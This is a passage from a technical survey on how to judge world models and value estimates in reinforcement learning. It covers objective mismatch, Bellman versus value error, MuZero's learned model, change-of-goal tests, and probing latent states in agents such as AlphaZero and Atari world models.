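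With latent prediction, the encoder needed about 35 times as many training updates to reach the same reconstruction error. Its latent states also varied in fewer directions, with 177 accounting for 95% of the variance instead of 388, which Scardecchia and Yang describe as a mild form of collapse. They reduced the conflict between prediction and reconstruction by giving the decoder an earlier frame, so that the latent state only had to encode what had changed. A good reconstruction from such a decoder is weaker evidence about what the latent state contains, because much of the picture may come from the earlier frame.

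### Errors that compound

A one-step loss starts each prediction from a real state or observation. In a rollout, the model's own predictions become its inputs, so earlier errors affect later predictions. How much this matters depends on the environment. In CartPole, an error of 0.001 units per step in the cart's position amounts to 0.1 units after 100 steps if the errors only add up. But the pole falls faster the further it leans, so errors in its angle grow. If they grow by 8% per step, a new error of 0.001 degrees at each step adds up to about 0.6 degrees after 50 steps and 27 degrees after 100, well past the 12-degree limit.

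TD-MPC2's loss covers several steps of a rollout, with less weight on later ones, while LeWM's covers only one step. To limit accumulated errors, Maes and colleagues have LeWM carry out only the first few actions of each plan and then plan again from a new image. When they decoded its rollouts of a robot arm into pictures, the pictures showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve details such as the angle of the gripper.

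Singh compared three trained versions of LeWM whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames away, the more accurate versions reached it more often. At 100 frames, the least accurate version reached the goal 80% of the time. The other two succeeded 26% and 14% of the time, and on average finished further from the goal than random actions did. Each version was trained only once, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

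*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines the same case and attributes the failure to the planner's objective rather than to compounding errors. It concludes that the model already had what it needed to reach distant goals. LeWM's planner relies on the distance between latent states. As the example with rescaled position and velocity showed, that distance can be a poor guide even when the model is accurate, so a bad plan does not prove that the model's predictions are bad.

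### The data behind the number

A low loss is evidence of accurate prediction only on data similar to the test data, and a skilled CartPole agent's data include few steep pole angles. Lambert and colleagues trained CartPole models on data from a learning agent and tested them on a grid of states covering the whole environment. The error on the grid rose rapidly, even though the loss on the agent's own data was still improving after 500 training passes.

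There is a mathematical link between a low loss and the usefulness of a model. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the following bound:

|J_model − J_real| ≤ √2 γR / (1 − γ)² × (√ε_model + 2√ε_policy)

J is a policy's expected discounted reward in the model or in the real environment, γ is the discount factor, and R is the largest possible reward per step. ε_model is the model's average error on the collected data, measured as a KL divergence, and ε_policy is a limit on how far the policy can depart from the one that collected the data.

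If both errors are zero, the model evaluates the policy perfectly. But with a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front is about 14,000. A model error of 0.01 then gives a bound of 1,400 even for the policy that collected the data, although no policy can earn more than 100. To guarantee an estimate within 10 points of the policy's true return, the model error could be at most about 0.0000005. Models with larger errors may still be useful, but the bound does not guarantee it.

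### Objective mismatch

Lambert and colleagues introduced the term objective mismatch for a problem with this kind of training. The model learns to predict accurately, but its purpose is to help a planner earn reward. They trained 1,000 models for CartPole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned by using it.

Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but this trend broke down as the test data covered more of the environment. Neither task showed a clear trend on data representing the full state space. The expert data for half-cheetah was also complicated by a failure from which the robot could not recover, which split the rewards into two clusters.

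The mismatch also appeared within single training runs. CartPole models trained on the grid reached their highest reward long before their lowest validation loss, so the version with the lowest loss was worse for control than an earlier one.

Lambert and colleagues then searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with a CartPole model that earned a reward of 176 and had a log-likelihood of 4.827. They changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, which reduced the reward to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. The two models produced similar plans, except for a peak in the control signal at one moment. This search shows that a model can have a low loss and still control poorly, but the thousands of other models are better evidence of how often ordinary training produces that combination.

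*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky et al., 2021) explains that an accurate model can still produce a bad policy, and an inaccurate one can be good enough. The policy may learn to reach the few states where an accurate model is wrong, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller did, or it may never visit the states where an inaccurate model makes its mistakes.

### Errors that change decisions

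Suppose a push to the left would leave the pole leaning by 1.0 degree and a push to the right by 1.6 degrees, so the left push is better. A model that predicts 4.0 and 4.6 degrees has a squared error of 9 for each push but still ranks them correctly, while a model that predicts 1.5 and 1.1 degrees has a squared error of only 0.25 for each but ranks them in the wrong order.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. They tested four kinds of world model on four tasks, comparing 300 action sequences from each starting point. In 14 of the 16 model-task combinations, most of the error was common to all the sequences. In six of those 14, correcting only the error that differed between sequences led to better choices than correcting the common error, even though it left a larger total error.

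Errors can also affect variables that have no bearing on the decision. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the 12 state variables, such as the position of a wandering object, are irrelevant to this task. They added noise to different variables in a perfect model. Two of these models had almost equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model that had noise only in irrelevant variables and 37% of the time with the one that had noise in relevant variables.

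Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total prediction error and success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant variables. Some of this result follows from the design, because the planner reads only the relevant variables. Using the measure elsewhere requires knowing which variables matter, and an attempt to estimate this from a learned model failed. The relevant variables also change with the task. When one of the irrelevant variables began to determine which goal was correct, the ranking of the models reversed.

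### Remedies

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose ways to align prediction with reward. The most common approach is value equivalence, described earlier. Distribution correction adjusts for differences between the training data and the situations in which the agent uses the model. Control-as-inference derives the model's and the policy's objectives from a single probability problem. Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the network's calculation, so training can adjust the model and the policy towards the same goal.

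These remedies can make a model less informative about the environment. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy on one objective, and they prove that in environments with chance events the best model under that objective is optimistic. It multiplies the true probability of each sequence of events by its total reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are two possible sequences, equally likely, with rewards of 30 and 10, the model gives them probabilities of 75% and 25% instead of 50% each. This may speed up learning, but the model's probabilities no longer match the environment's.

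### Language agents trained on wrong observations

Developers also train language models to predict what they will observe after an action, hoping that this will help them act better. If their scores improve, one possible explanation is that they have learned more about the environment. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026), Che, Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by training some agents to predict the wrong observations, which were real and came from the same environment but belonged to different transitions. Another group received random rewards that did not depend on its predictions.

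The table shows their results for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, when agents could choose from a list of possible actions.

| | No extra training | True observations | Wrong observations | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 45.8% | 57.0% | 27.3% | 52.8% |
| Success in a single attempt | 11.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | 56.2% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
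| Steps spent in repeated cycles | 24.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The agents trained on wrong observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. Correct observations gave a small further advantage in single attempts. This advantage disappeared without the list of actions, where the success rate was 9.0% with correct observations and 14.5% with wrong ones.

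Across two environments and two training methods, agents given wrong targets had prediction accuracy 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points lower than agents given true ones. The largest drop was in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Single-attempt success there stayed below 2% in every group, so it provides little evidence about how the targets affected the agents' actions. Che and colleagues found that the trained agents considered more alternative actions and repeated themselves less, regardless of their targets. These habits may account for much of the agents' improvement.

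The audit does not show that knowledge of the environment is useless for acting. Training on wrong observations changes an agent's predictions, but the knowledge it uses to choose actions might be stored elsewhere in the network and remain intact. Prediction accuracy would then underestimate what the agent knows. In the Pong models, by contrast, the loss could be low even with the ball missing.

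## What reward, value error and Bellman error say

A prediction loss measures how well a world model predicts what happens next. Reward, value error and Bellman error relate more directly to the task. Reward measures how well the agent acts. Value error measures how far the agent's value estimates are from the true values, and Bellman error measures how inconsistent its estimates for successive states are with each other.

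### Reward as evidence

A high reward shows that the whole agent acts well in the situations where researchers test it, but not which component is responsible. For example, someone who saw only TD-MPC2's high reward on the swing-up task might have credited its latent dynamics model, which was poor.

Reward also doesn't show which facts the agent uses. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down with its paddle, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which agents relied on the opponent's paddle to return the ball, and did worse when the experimenters hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Maps of the image regions that most influenced these agents had highlighted the ball as well as both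 paddles, so the agents had appeared to be tracking the ball.

Blüml and colleagues tested several types of agent on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most of the variations make the game easier or change only its appearance. In one, the cars in a road-crossing game stand still, and in another, the Pong opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Scores fell for every type of agent, although one type, IMPALA, still averaged above human level. People who had practised the original games adapted much better. The lower scores show that the agents' policies depended on something the variations changed. But new colours alone can disrupt an encoder, so a lower score doesn't always mean that there is a gap in what the agent has learned about the game's rules.

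### How value error and Bellman error are related

Let Q(s, a) be an agent's estimate of the value of taking action a in state s and then following a policy π, and let Q^π(s, a) be the true value. The value error is the difference between them:

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)

Measuring it requires the true value, which researchers usually estimate by running the policy many times and averaging the discounted rewards. The Bellman error needs only one step. It compares the estimate with the next reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action:

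ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The true values satisfy Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γQ^π(s′, a′)] exactly. Writing each estimate as the true value plus its error, and subtracting this equation, leaves

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error is therefore the value error at the current step minus the discounted expected value error at the next step. If both errors have the same sign, they largely cancel.

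Suppose a CartPole agent never drops the pole, so with a discount of 0.99 the true value is always 100. One value function gives 110 at every step, and another alternates between 100.1 and 99.9.

| Estimates | Value error | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 10 | 110 − (1 + 0.99 × 110) = 0.1 |
| 100.1, then 99.9, and so on | +0.1, then −0.1 | 100.1 − (1 + 0.99 × 99.9) ≈ 0.2, then −0.2 |

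The second value function is 100 times as accurate, but its Bellman error is twice as large.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* how loosely the Bellman error constrains the value error. The value error in a state is the discounted sum of the expected Bellman errors from that state onwards, so it is zero if the Bellman error is zero for every state and action. With a discount γ of 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.1 at every step adds up to a value error of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while errors that alternate in sign mostly cancel. If the average size of the Bellman error under the policy is C, the average size of the value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and C = 1, that range is about 0.5 to 100. The two CartPole examples lie at opposite ends of this range.

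Even a Bellman error of zero does not guarantee accurate value estimates if the data leave out transitions that the policy would encounter. Consider an environment with no rewards, where every true value is 0, and a dataset with a single transition from one state to another. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second have a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The dataset has no transition that starts from the second state, so it cannot show that the estimate of 100 is wrong. Infinitely many other pairs of wrong estimates also give an error of zero.

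### Experiments with simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by training value functions for expert policies on five simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts the estimates for both the current and the next state until they agree. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, trains the current state's estimate to match a fixed copy of the next state's estimate, and periodically updates that copy. The simulators and policies are deterministic, so the Bellman error can be calculated exactly.

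With a million transitions from the expert policy, residual minimisation produced the lowest Bellman errors but typically the highest value errors. The gap widened when the data came from noisier versions of the policy, as in the results for a humanoid robot. The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are percentages of the average true value.

| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
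|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 633.68 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

At the highest noise level, the method with a Bellman error almost 7,000 times as large was about six times as accurate.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that, on the policy's own data, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among value functions trained by the same method. A falling Bellman error in such a run is therefore some evidence that the estimates are improving, but Bellman error is a poor basis for comparing agents trained in different ways. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises was no better a guide to value error. DQN trains its network in a similar way, so its loss curve is weak evidence of how accurately a CartPole agent predicts the time until the pole falls.

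### Value errors in agents that plan

A value error is always relative to a policy, and agents that plan often have two policies. TD-MPC2's planner tries out action sequences in the latent dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards and adds the estimated value of the final state. This value is the expected return if a separate policy network, rather than the planner, chose the later actions.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot that had to stand, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159% and 746% too high on two humanoid tasks. They attribute this to the planner's role in collecting the data. An agent that followed its value estimates would visit an overvalued state and discover the mistake. If a planner looks far enough ahead to choose a better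 route, the agent never visits that state and the error remains.

Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the error relative to the planner's return into two parts:

estimate − planner's value = (estimate − policy network's value) + (policy network's value − planner's value)

Lin and colleagues measured the first part. The second part would remain even if the value network learned its own target perfectly. Ye and Elsheikh measured the total error for two newer agents whose policy networks learn to match the planner. On a humanoid running task, one agent's error was between 55% and 82% at three points in training, while the other's fell from 69% to 29%.

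Agents can score well despite such errors because an overestimate shared by all candidate plans doesn't change their ranking. Lin and colleagues also prove that planning H steps ahead reduces the dependence on accurate values by a factor of at least γ^(H−1). For a three-step plan with a discount γ of 0.99, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

Value estimates may also be inaccurate for a policy better than any the agent has tried. *Dream-MPC* (2026) applied TD-MPC2's value networks to the behaviour of a stronger agent controlling a running dog. Networks trained without planning greatly underestimated the returns and gave nearly the same value for every episode. Those trained with planning had much smaller errors, perhaps because the planner had explored more of the good actions.

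### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero's world model learns only from quantities tied to the task. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions:

- An encoder h turns past observations into a latent state, z⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- A dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, (rᵏ, zᵏ) = g(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
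- A prediction function f returns action probabilities and a value for a latent state, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(zᵏ).

To choose an action, MuZero runs a tree search. It repeatedly uses g to extend a tree of possible action sequences, and uses the outputs of f to choose which branches to explore. Each extension is called a simulation. The action probabilities from f serve as a policy prior, which steers the search towards actions with higher probabilities.

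During training, MuZero starts from a recorded observation and applies g to the next K actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors along the way:

loss = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ (policy loss + value loss) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ reward loss + c‖θ‖²

The target for the reward is the reward the agent received. The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next n rewards plus the search's discounted value estimate for the state after them. The target for the policy is the share of the search's simulations that went to each action. The last term discourages large weights θ. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5.

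No term in the loss compares a latent state with an observation or an environment state. Since CartPole's rewards carry little information, almost everything the latent state encodes about the pole has to come from the value and policy terms.

MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, which was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. To see how much the model contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the amount of search after training. In Go, MuZero did as well as a search with a perfect model, even with about 100 times as much search time as in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and the policy network alone played well. The Atari scores are therefore weaker evidence of an accurate model than the Go results. Search still mattered during training,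 since agents trained with more simulations per move scored much higher in Ms. Pacman.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

Training on rewards and values should push the model towards value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close MuZero's model comes. They trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with what the same actions earned in the real environment.

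When evaluating the agent's own behaviour, the model was almost exactly right over very short horizons. Its errors grew with each step, even within the horizon used in training, which was ten steps for CartPole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

He and colleagues then evaluated every possible action sequence of a fixed length, including all 256 eight-step sequences in CartPole. In all three environments, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In CartPole, the sum of rewards over eight steps changes only if the episode ends early, so these errors are essentially mistakes about when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. A skilled agent's own actions seldom lead to either outcome.

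In another test, they used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

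These errors limit what planning can achieve. He and colleagues gave all actions equal prior probability, so that the policy network no longer guided the search, and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. This search worked to some extent with the learned model in CartPole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy prior, planning improved on the policy network in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with the real dynamics did. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy network.

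The prior appears to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. In CartPole after 2,000 training steps, searches guided by the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and had smaller value errors than searches without it. He et al. speculate that MuZero's success may come more from the richer representation the model gives the policy and value networks than from planning.

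The free-search test was demanding because its rollouts in Lunar Lander ran for up to 128 steps, while the model was trained on ten-step rollouts. MuZero normally relies on its value network to avoid such long rollouts. The failure shows that the model is not a general simulator of the spacecraft, but it could still be useful in MuZero's own, more guided search.

### Later tests of MuZero

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, with a decoder that turns predicted latent states back into pictures. The pictures became less accurate over longer rollouts, especially in Atari, where they deteriorated badly beyond the five steps used in training.

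Individual value estimates in Go also became worse with depth, but some were too high and others too low, so averages over 15 or 30 successive states had much smaller errors. Tree search uses such averages. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stopped growing. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and had no effect in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play became worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. A model can therefore support long searches despite inaccurate individual predictions, but this depends on the game. Guei and colleagues studied one main model per game. They also included the decoder in training, so standard MuZero may represent these games somewhat differently.

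The loss can favor a less accurate model if the dynamics function outputs random samples. Suppose the next state is equally likely to have a value of 0 or 100. A model that samples with exactly these probabilities is wrong by 100 half the time, so its average squared error is 5,000. A model that always predicts a state with a value of 40 has an average squared error of (40² + 60²)/2 = 2,600. The second model has a lower loss, although its expected value is wrong by 10 and the first model's is exactly right.

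Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this problem affects a family of losses that includes MuZero's. These losses penalise variation in the model's predicted values even when the environment really varies. Subtracting an estimate of that variation corrects the loss for training the model. The standard MuZero model avoids the problem because it is deterministic. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead in a random environment. In the example above, such a model could predict a single state with a value of 50. That value would be correct, but the model would not show that the environment has two possible outcomes.

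### Accuracy only where the agent goes

None of this necessarily makes a model worse for choosing actions. Zidan and colleagues argue that one cannot judge a world model separately from the method that learns a policy from it. On this view, it does no harm if a CartPole model is wrong about pushes the agent would never make.

This reply explains how agents with flawed models can earn high rewards, provided that the policy and the goal stay the same. But learning changes the policy, and He and colleagues found that early models evaluated later policies inaccurately. MuZero still improves because it keeps collecting data as its behaviour changes. Its model is accurate enough to help with the next small improvement, but not to find a much better policy in one step.

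Changing the goal is a harder test. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces one with two goals at opposite ends of an environment. At first, one goal is worth 4 points and the other 2. After the agent has learned this task, the first goal drops to 1 point, and the agent trains for a while confined to a small area around it. The agent then starts from elsewhere. If it has a good model and planner, it should head straight for the second goal, because it has already learned the way there. The score is the number of further training steps, each weighted by the share of test runs that fail, so an ideal agent scores 0.

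In a small grid world, a model-free method learned a single task about as fast as a model-based method slowed down by irrelevant inputs, with scores of 30,090 and 32,980. After the goal changed, the model-free method scored 14,920 and the model-based method scored 0. Their performance on the single task had given almost no sign of this difference.

On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the best MuZero setting scored 2,240 after the change, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method (lower is better). Without the earlier training, MuZero did worse than the model-free method, scoring 15,210 compared with 12,550. MuZero had therefore learned something reusable, but it was still well short of ideal. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that this may be because some of its predictions assume that the agent will keep following its usual policy. They found a clear case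 of this with simple models that predict several steps ahead from only the current state and the first action. A five-step model learned a single task faster than a one-step model, but after the goal changed it scored 34,770, compared with 1,680 for the one-step model.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) ran a revised version of the test on DreamerV2 and a related agent, PlaNet. Both controlled a two-jointed arm from images, and neither adapted to the new rewards while training only near the changed target. When DreamerV2 kept its old data, its model still overestimated the reward for that target. When the experimenters deleted the old data, the model learned the new reward, but its reward predictions for the rest of the environment became wrong.

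These failures were in predicting rewards, and the agent may still have predicted the arm's movements correctly. A change-of-goal test, like any test based on reward, measures the whole agent, not just its model. In a grid world, Wan and colleagues compared two methods that learned the same kind of one-step model. The method that updated the values of randomly chosen states adapted, but the one that updated only the value of its current state failed because the new information never reached the rest of its value function.

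More data can repair a model after some changes. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) let a DreamerV3 agent continue learning while it drove a small car. The agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in the car's dynamics and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. The study did not test changes in reward.

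## Reading state variables from a network with probes

Probes give more direct evidence than reward does about what information the latent state contains. If a small model can predict the angle of the pole from an agent's activations alone, the activations must contain information about the angle.

### Training and scoring a probe

To probe a CartPole agent for the pole's angle, an experimenter runs the agent for many episodes and saves the latent state at each step, together with the true angle from the simulator. The agent's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, so the probe can use only information that the latent state already contains.

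A linear probe multiplies each activation z by a weight w and adds up the results:

predicted angle = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Regression finds the weights and the constant b that minimize squared error on the training data. A nonlinear probe is usually a network with one or two hidden layers.

The experimenter then tests the probe on whole episodes left out of its training. If only individual steps were left out, the probe could do well by memorising the angles of neighbouring steps, which are almost identical. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider split their data by episode. They also trained separate probes for the sine and cosine of each angle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction but very different numbers.

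The usual score is R², which compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the mean:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the mean)

Suppose the true angles at three steps are −2, 0 and 2 degrees. Guessing the mean, 0, gives a total squared error of 8 and an R² of 0. A probe that is off by half a degree each time has a total squared error of 0.75 and an R² of 0.91. A probe that predicts 2, 0 and −2 has a total squared error of 32 and an R² of −3. Probes with many weights and little training data often have a negative R² on new episodes, because they fit coincidences in the training data.

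R² also depends on how much the variable varies. If a probe's typical error is 0.5 degrees and the pole's angle has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, R² is 1 − 0.25/25 = 0.99. If a skilled agent keeps the pole so steady that the standard deviation is only 0.5 degrees, the same error gives an R² of 0.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how much data it is trained on. *PhyLatent* (2026) probed LeWM, one of the world models described earlier, for the physical state in a task called Cube. For the same network, R² was 0.27 with 1% of the probe's training data and 0.74 with all of it.

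### Controls

A high R² may have little to do with what the agent learned, so careful studies compare it with controls.

One control is to probe a network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network still passes on much of its input, which a probe may be able to read. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents to play chess on small boards. In their larger network, probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before training. They attribute this to the network's size and to its skip connections, which carry information past some layers.

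Another control shuffles the labels, pairing each latent state with the true value from some other moment. The probe then has no real relationship to learn, so a good score would reveal a fault in the test.

A third control trains the probe on the raw input, such as the pixels of the image. If this probe does as well as one trained on the latent state, the network didn't need to compute anything for the probe to succeed. The network can only make information already in its input easier to read. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted image, which contains exactly as much information as the original but is far harder to understand.

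### Linear and nonlinear probes

If an agent stores the velocity mixed with the square of the position, as in the earlier example, a linear probe cannot recover the velocity exactly but a nonlinear probe can. A gap between the two probes' scores suggests that the information is present in a form that takes further calculation to extract. Linearly readable information is easier for the agent to use, since the next layer of its network, like a linear probe, starts by taking weighted sums.

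A nonlinear probe with enough capacity and data can do much of the calculation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about how the network organises its knowledge. A linear probe, however, can miss facts that the network does store.

The choice between linear and nonlinear probes can change which of two models looks better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compared LeWM with a faster version on a block-pushing task. Linear probes read the block's angle more accurately from LeWM, while nonlinear probes read it more accurately from the faster model. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an extra training target made positions in the TwoRoom task harder to read with a linear probe but easier with a nonlinear one.

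### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues tested whether its network represented concepts that human players use. Some concepts were simple, such as having both bishops, while others came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The team used positions from human games to train linear probes on each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points in AlphaZero's training. A penalty on the weights limited each probe to a small share of the block's 16,384 activations.

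Early in AlphaZero's training, probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position poorly, but after 64,000 training steps their R² was above 0.75 in blocks beyond the tenth. Many concepts began to get easier to read at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in later blocks. This suggests that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, before any tree search.

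Other concepts, such as the balance of material, were easiest to read from early blocks and much harder to read from later ones. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or converted it into a nonlinear form. Either way, probing only the last block would have missed it.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately, while AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them. The probe was apparently measuring something close to Stockfish's score, but not the score itself.

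McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. For example, if a CartPole agent tends to move the cart in the direction the pole is leaning, a probe for the pole's angle may partly be reading the cart's velocity.

### Navigation agents

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduced iSEE, a method for agents that move through simulated rooms. Some of the agents had to find an object, and others had to reach a given point. Each agent had a recurrent memory of 512 units. Skilled agents rarely collide or retrace their steps, so Dwivedi and colleagues fed the networks recordings of routes that a person had steered, with deliberate mistakes. Their probes were ensembles of decision trees, which can capture nonlinear relationships.

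Probes on the best object-finding agent predicted whether the spot just ahead was free with a correlation of 0.45, clearly better than probes on untrained networks. For the point-finding agents, probes on untrained networks also did well, partly because of the position sensor. Even with that sensor replaced by noise, training did not improve the predictions for the agent whose image encoder had been pre-trained on photographs. Its information about obstacles seems to have come from that pre-training rather than from learning to navigate.

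Dwivedi and colleagues then tested whether the agents used the information that the probes had found. They ranked the memory units by how much each contributed to a probe's predictions, then removed the top units by fixing them at their average values. In the object-finding agent, removing the ten units most relevant to the target's visibility made its routes far less efficient, while removing 50 random units had little effect. Removing the units most relevant to obstacles also made routes less efficient, but the agent found its target more often, perhaps because it explored more.

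Removing units to test whether an agent relies on a variable can mislead, because the same units may also carry information about another variable. In one point-finding agent, removing the 50 units most relevant to its distance from its starting point reduced its success rate almost to zero. Six of those units were also among the most relevant to its distance from the target, and removing only those six drastically reduced it too.

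In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of work to a physical robot, which they ran for 262 episodes. The agent was model-free, but they found information in its memory about the layout of the scene and the area it had explored. They also found fairly precise plans over a limited horizon.

### Two world models of Atari games

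In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (March 2026) applied probes to two world models that work in very different ways. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens from a learned list of 512, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND, a diffusion model, generates the next image by gradually removing noise. It uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages to a narrow bottleneck and then expands it again.

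Zhang recorded every layer's activations for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, and took the true positions and scores from each game's memory. The Breakout results are the R² values at each model's best layer.

| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
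| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Control: raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Control: random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Control: shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score show very little about the models, because a linear probe recovers both equally well from the raw pixels. The paddle moves along a fixed line, and the game displays the score on the screen. The paddle result would look impressive without the raw-pixel control, because the probe fails completely on the random network.

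The ball's position is better evidence, although the pixels contain it as well. For a white ball on a black background, a weighted sum of the pixels could give the position exactly. The pixel probe probably failed because it overfitted, since a 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers and each probe had only 8,000 training frames. The comparison shows that the models make the ball's position easier to read from limited data, although the vertical position remains hard to read.

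In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because the scene has no bricks and fewer objects. These scores come from real frames, so they don't rule out faults like those Lu and colleagues found when policies played inside Pong world models. Finding such faults also requires probing the states the models predict during a rollout.

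The two models also differed in how probe scores changed across layers. In IRIS, the R² for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout was 0.83 before the transformer and 0.84 to 0.85 throughout it. In DIAMOND, it was as low as −1.45 in the early stages, peaked at 0.81 in the bottleneck and fell again as the network expanded the image. At one of these later stages, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe 0.91, so the information was still there, but in a form the linear probe could not read. This dip almost disappeared in Pong.

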